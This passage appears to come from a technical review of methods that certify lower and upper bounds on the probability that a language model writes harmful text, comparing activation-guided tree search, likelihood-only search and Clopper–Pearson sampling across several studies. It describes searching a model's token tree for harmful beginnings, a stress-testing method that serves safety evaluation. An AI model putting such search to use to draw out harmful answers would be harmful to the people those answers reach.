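The branches leaving a node have probabilities that sum to one, so its children together have the same probability as the node itself. Repeating this step down to the finished answers gives, for any beginning $u$,

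$$\sum_{s\text{ begins with }u}p(s\mid x)=p(u\mid x)$$

If every answer that begins with $u$ is harmful, the search can add $p(u\mid x)$ to the total without searching below that node. Suppose a model writes such an opening with probability 0.01. Finding it raises the lower bound from 0 to 0.01, even though the opening may have billions of possible endings. Finding a second such opening on another branch, with probability 0.004, raises the bound to 0.014.

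In general, let $B$ be a set of harmful beginnings, none of which is the start of another. Then

$$\sum_{u\in B}p(u\mid x)\;\le\;P(A\mid x)$$

because the unexplored branches cannot have negative probability. Such a bound is called sound: it holds with certainty, not with 95% confidence. Besides a reliable judge, it requires that a harmful beginning stay harmful whatever follows. Nazeri and colleagues call this the closure property.

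### The search

The search needs a rough idea of which beginnings lead to harm. For each prompt, the researchers collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers from an unrestricted model. They subtract the average internal activations for the harmless answers from the average for the harmful ones, which gives a direction associated with harm. The search then works as follows:

1. Start with the empty answer.
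2. Choose the unexpanded node with the highest score.
3. Run the model on it, and add a child for each of the $K$ likeliest next tokens.
4. Have the judge check each child. If it is harmful, add its probability to the bound and don't expand it. Otherwise, compute its score and keep it in the tree.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until half the token budget is gone.
6. Spend the other half on extending the most promising nodes with the likeliest token each time, until the text is harmful or reaches the length limit.

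The score of a beginning $u$ is

$$\left(\frac{b}{\text{length of }u}+\sum_{l}\cos(v_l,r_l(u))\right)p(u\mid x)$$

Here $r_l(u)$ is the model's activations at layer $l$, and the cosine measures how closely they point in the harmful direction $v_l$. The constant $b$ allows short beginnings to be considered even if their cosines are negative.

A poor direction wastes the budget and leaves the bound low, but cannot make it invalid. For the bound to hold, the search must count each harmful node only once. The published pseudocode for step 6 never removes a node after finding it harmful, so a literal implementation could select the same node again and count it twice.

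The bound applies only to the decoding settings used to compute it, because the algorithm uses token probabilities after temperature and top-k are applied. Top-k rescales the surviving probabilities to sum to one, which makes every surviving string more likely. If the ten most likely tokens hold 95% of the probability at each of 20 steps, a 20-token beginning made of those tokens is $1/0.95^{20} \approx 2.8$ times as likely under top-10 sampling as without truncation. A valid lower bound for top-10 sampling can therefore exceed the true probability without truncation.

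Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*. They also keep only the most likely tokens, a strategy they take from *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025), but they assign the discarded probability to a state called "unknown" instead of rescaling the rest. The total probability of harmful continuations is therefore also a lower bound for the untruncated model.

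### The Clopper–Pearson interval

For comparison, Nazeri and colleagues sampled answers with the same token budget and computed the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion. For $h$ harmful answers among $n$, the 95% interval runs from $p_L$ to $p_U$, the solutions of

$$\sum_{k=h}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p_L^k(1-p_L)^{n-k}=0.025,\qquad \sum_{k=0}^{h}\binom{n}{k}p_U^k(1-p_U)^{n-k}=0.025$$

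If the true probability were $p_L$, a sample would contain $h$ or more harmful answers only 2.5% of the time. If it were $p_U$, a sample would contain $h$ or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The interval contains the true probability in at least 95% of samples, even when $n$ is small.

With no harmful answers, $p_L$ is zero and the second equation becomes the more cautious version of the rule of three:

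$$(1-p_U)^n=0.025$$

A different kind of confidence interval would not help much. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) compares four common ones and finds that they perform similarly when their width is measured relative to the probability.

### Results of seven experiments

Each experiment used one prompt and a budget of 1,000 tokens. The table shows the results at temperature 1.0 with top-10 sampling.

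| Experiment | Model | Lower bound from the search | Harmful share of sampled answers | Clopper–Pearson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Phi-4 | $2.3\times10^{-14}$ | 0 | 0 to 0.264 |
| II | Llama 3.2 3B | $4.3\times10^{-7}$ | 0 | 0 to 0.052 |
| III | Llama 3.2 3B | $7.9\times10^{-10}$ | 0 | 0 to 0.092 |
| IV | Llama 3.2 3B | $1.8\times10^{-8}$ | 0 | 0 to 0.102 |
| V | Llama 3.1 8B | $1.3\times10^{-17}$ | 0 | 0 to 0.064 |
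| VI | Llama 3.1 8B | $4.2\times10^{-9}$ | 0.086 | 0.024 to 0.207 |
| VII | Llama 3.1 8B | $5.2\times10^{-16}$ | 0.047 | 0.006 to 0.161 |

The upper limits are high because the samples were tiny. The limit of 0.264 in experiment I corresponds to only about 12 answers, and the limit of 0.052 in experiment II to

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.025}{\ln(1-0.052)}\approx69$$

If users sent the second prompt a million times a day, the lower bound of $4.3\times10^{-7}$ would mean at least one hit every two or three days on average. The bound for Phi-4 only guarantees one every 120,000 years. It proves that the answer is possible under top-10 sampling, but gives almost no information about how often to expect it.

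Sampling gave a lower limit of zero in the two experiments described in the main text, but not in the last two in the appendix, although the main text says it always did. The intervals for those last two correspond to 4 harmful answers out of 46 and 2 out of 42. Their lower limits are about six million and eleven trillion times the bounds from the search, so the search must have missed nearly all the probability of harmful answers.

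The bounds also depend heavily on which branches the search explores. In experiment V, changing from top-10 to top-20 raised the bound from $1.3\times10^{-17}$ to $2.2\times10^{-7}$. This 17-billion-fold increase probably occurred because the search found a better branch, not because of a comparable increase in danger. A higher bound for one model or setting is therefore no evidence that it is riskier than another, and a bound of zero, which the search returned for Phi-4 at temperature 0.2, is no evidence of safety.

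The similar search by Cooper and colleagues did much better on memorized text, where a few near copies can hold most of the probability.

The search can still help find examples. In one experiment, it found an odd fragment that was regularly among the model's ten most likely tokens and led to harmful answers. Developers could train the model on such cases.

### Word lists as a stand-in for harm

In experiments I to III, an answer counts as harmful if it contains any of three listed phrases. This test wrongly includes refusals that mention one of the phrases and misses dangerous advice that avoids them. In experiment III, the phrases are names of ordinary software tools, which could also appear in advice on protecting a network. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) point out in *HaloGuard 2.0* that harmful and harmless answers on a topic share much of their vocabulary but differ in how specific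 and usable the information is.

The guarantee therefore covers the probability of writing a listed phrase, not of giving harmful help. A better judge would match the intended meaning more closely, but its errors would matter more here than in a random sample because the search selects for text that the judge flags. If the correct total is $10^{-14}$, one wrongly flagged beginning with probability $10^{-10}$ makes the bound 10,000 times too high.

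### When later words change the meaning

Closure always holds for word lists, since a phrase stays in the answer once the model has written it. It doesn't always hold for meanings, because later text can change them. For example, "The capital of France is London" may continue with ", wrote one pupil, but the right answer is Paris". An answer may also set out a fraudulent sales pitch to explain how to recognise it.

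Suppose a beginning has probability $10^{-6}$ and seems to state a falsehood, but the model retracts it in 90% of the continuations. The search adds $10^{-6}$ to the bound, although only $10^{-7}$ belongs to the event. The total can then exceed the true probability, so it is no longer a guaranteed lower bound.

Closure is more reasonable for dangerous instructions, because a warning at the end doesn't remove the information. It also suits software that monitors an answer while the user reads it. Once the classifier of Lenin and colleagues flags an answer, the verdict stays "unsafe", and *Kelp* (2025) describes a similar policy of stopping the output at the first harmful content. But these rules for when to intervene don't show what the finished answer would have meant.

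Some models can retract text they have already generated. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024) trains models to produce a reset marker after an unsafe beginning and start again, and software deletes everything before the marker. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) describes a model that rewrites only the harmful part. Such models can be much more likely to generate harmful text than to deliver it to the user.

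One solution is to judge only finished answers, but then one judgment of a beginning can no longer count for all its continuations. Kapoor and colleagues judge only the ends of their branches, but they cut the branches off after eight tokens, when most longer answers are still unfinished.

Another option is to redefine the event so that closure holds. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) counts an answer as toxic if a classifier gives any beginning of it a high enough toxicity score. This makes the bound valid, but it also counts answers as toxic when they seem so only until the sentence is complete.

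A third possibility is to weight each beginning by the chance that it leads to a harmful answer. If the beginnings $u$ together cover the whole tree without overlapping,

$$P(A\mid x)=\sum_u p(u\mid x)\,P(A\mid x,u)$$

*Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier to predict how likely a beginning is to lead to harmful text. For each training beginning, the paper samples 16 continuations from four models and averages their harm scores. A lower bound would require continuations from the model under test. If 100 of these were sampled and all were harmful, the Clopper–Pearson lower limit on the chance of a harmful continuation would be $0.025^{1/100}$, or about 0.96. The search could then add 0.96 times the beginning's probability without assuming closure, but the result would hold with 97.5% confidence instead of certainty. With several beginnings, the confidence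 in the total would be lower unless each limit was stricter.

### Searching by likelihood alone

Wadhwa and colleagues also search the tree, but they always expand the most likely unresolved beginning and don't use the model's activations. They prove that no search of this kind can use fewer runs of the model than theirs to resolve every string above a chosen probability.

They compared this method with their own implementation of Nazeri and colleagues' search on two tests, insecure code and toxic text, with 50 prompts each. The prompts included instructions designed to produce violations. For each search, the table shows the number of prompts proved to have a violation probability above 10% and the average lower bound.

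| Test and model | Prompts, likelihood alone | Prompts, with activations | Average bound, likelihood alone | Average bound, with activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, Qwen3-4B | 19 | 12 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Code, Gemma-3 12B | 18 | 13 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Toxicity, Qwen3-4B | 8 | 6 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Toxicity, Gemma-3 12B | 47 | 20 | 0.70 | 0.34 |

Both searches had the same nominal budget, but the one with activations ran the model 1.1 to 1.8 times as often, because it also had to run the model on each child to score it. Violations were common on many of these prompts, so following the most likely branches soon led to some. Activations may be more useful when nearly all the likely branches are refusals, but the comparison doesn't test this.

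### Why upper bounds are harder

At any point, the search has divided the total probability of one into a harmful part $H$, a harmless part $S$ and an unresolved part $U$. The unresolved part could all be harmful or all be harmless, so

$$H\;\le\;P(A\mid x)\;\le\;H+U=1-S$$

A single harmful branch gives a positive lower bound. But to show that harm has a probability below $10^{-4}$, the search must find harmless answers with a total probability above 0.9999. Harmless text has no shortcut like closure, because a refusal can turn into harmful help. Several of the harmful answers that Nazeri and colleagues list open with a warning and then give the requested help. The search must therefore follow almost every likely answer to its end.

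Suppose a model always refuses, using 59,049 equally likely wordings. The search must still judge 58,459 of them to prove that the probability of harm is at most 0.01. Discarding unlikely tokens shortens the search but adds to the unresolved probability. Keeping at least 99% of the probability at each token guarantees that at least $0.99^T$ remains after $T$ tokens, according to the formula of Kapoor and colleagues. This guaranteed minimum is 92% after 8 tokens but only 28% after 128.

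Wadhwa and colleagues compute both bounds. The table shows the average unresolved probability for Qwen3-4B on 300 prompts per test, with answers of at most 32 tokens. The first column gives the probability above which the search resolved every string.

| Resolved down to | Unresolved, code | Runs of the model | Unresolved, toxicity | Runs of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | 0.393 | 219 | 0.268 | 82 |
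| $10^{-3}$ | 0.247 | 1,161 | 0.224 | 561 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 0.153 | 6,126 | 0.178 | 4,068 |

Each tenfold step takes five to seven times as many runs, and even the last step leaves 15% to 18% of the probability unresolved. A prompt counts as "safe" once the search proves that the probability of a violation is at most 10%, which would still allow up to 100,000 violations in a million answers. Even this standard is hard to meet when the model refuses. In 301 toxicity tests, a reasoning model's written reasoning ended in a decision to refuse, but the search could certify only one of the answer distributions as safe, because the refusals could be worded in too many ways, each too unlikely for the search to reach.

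Plain sampling compares better with the search than the paper's results suggest. The paper's sampling baseline adds up the likelihoods of the distinct answers it draws, so it also leaves most of the probability unresolved when there are many wordings. For Gemma-3 12B on 50 toxicity prompts, the baseline's bounds were 0.93 apart on average after about 2,150 model runs per prompt, while the search's were 0.26 apart after 544. But 2,150 runs produce at least 67 answers of up to 32 tokens, and counting the harmful ones among 67 answers gives a Clopper–Pearson interval at most about 0.25 wide. Counting would therefore have given a similar width with about four times as many runs, though with 95% confidence instead of certainty.

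When harm is rare, sampling answers and counting the harmful ones is also the more practical way to get an upper limit. If none of about 37,000 sampled answers is harmful, the upper limit is $10^{-4}$, no matter how many different ways the model can refuse.
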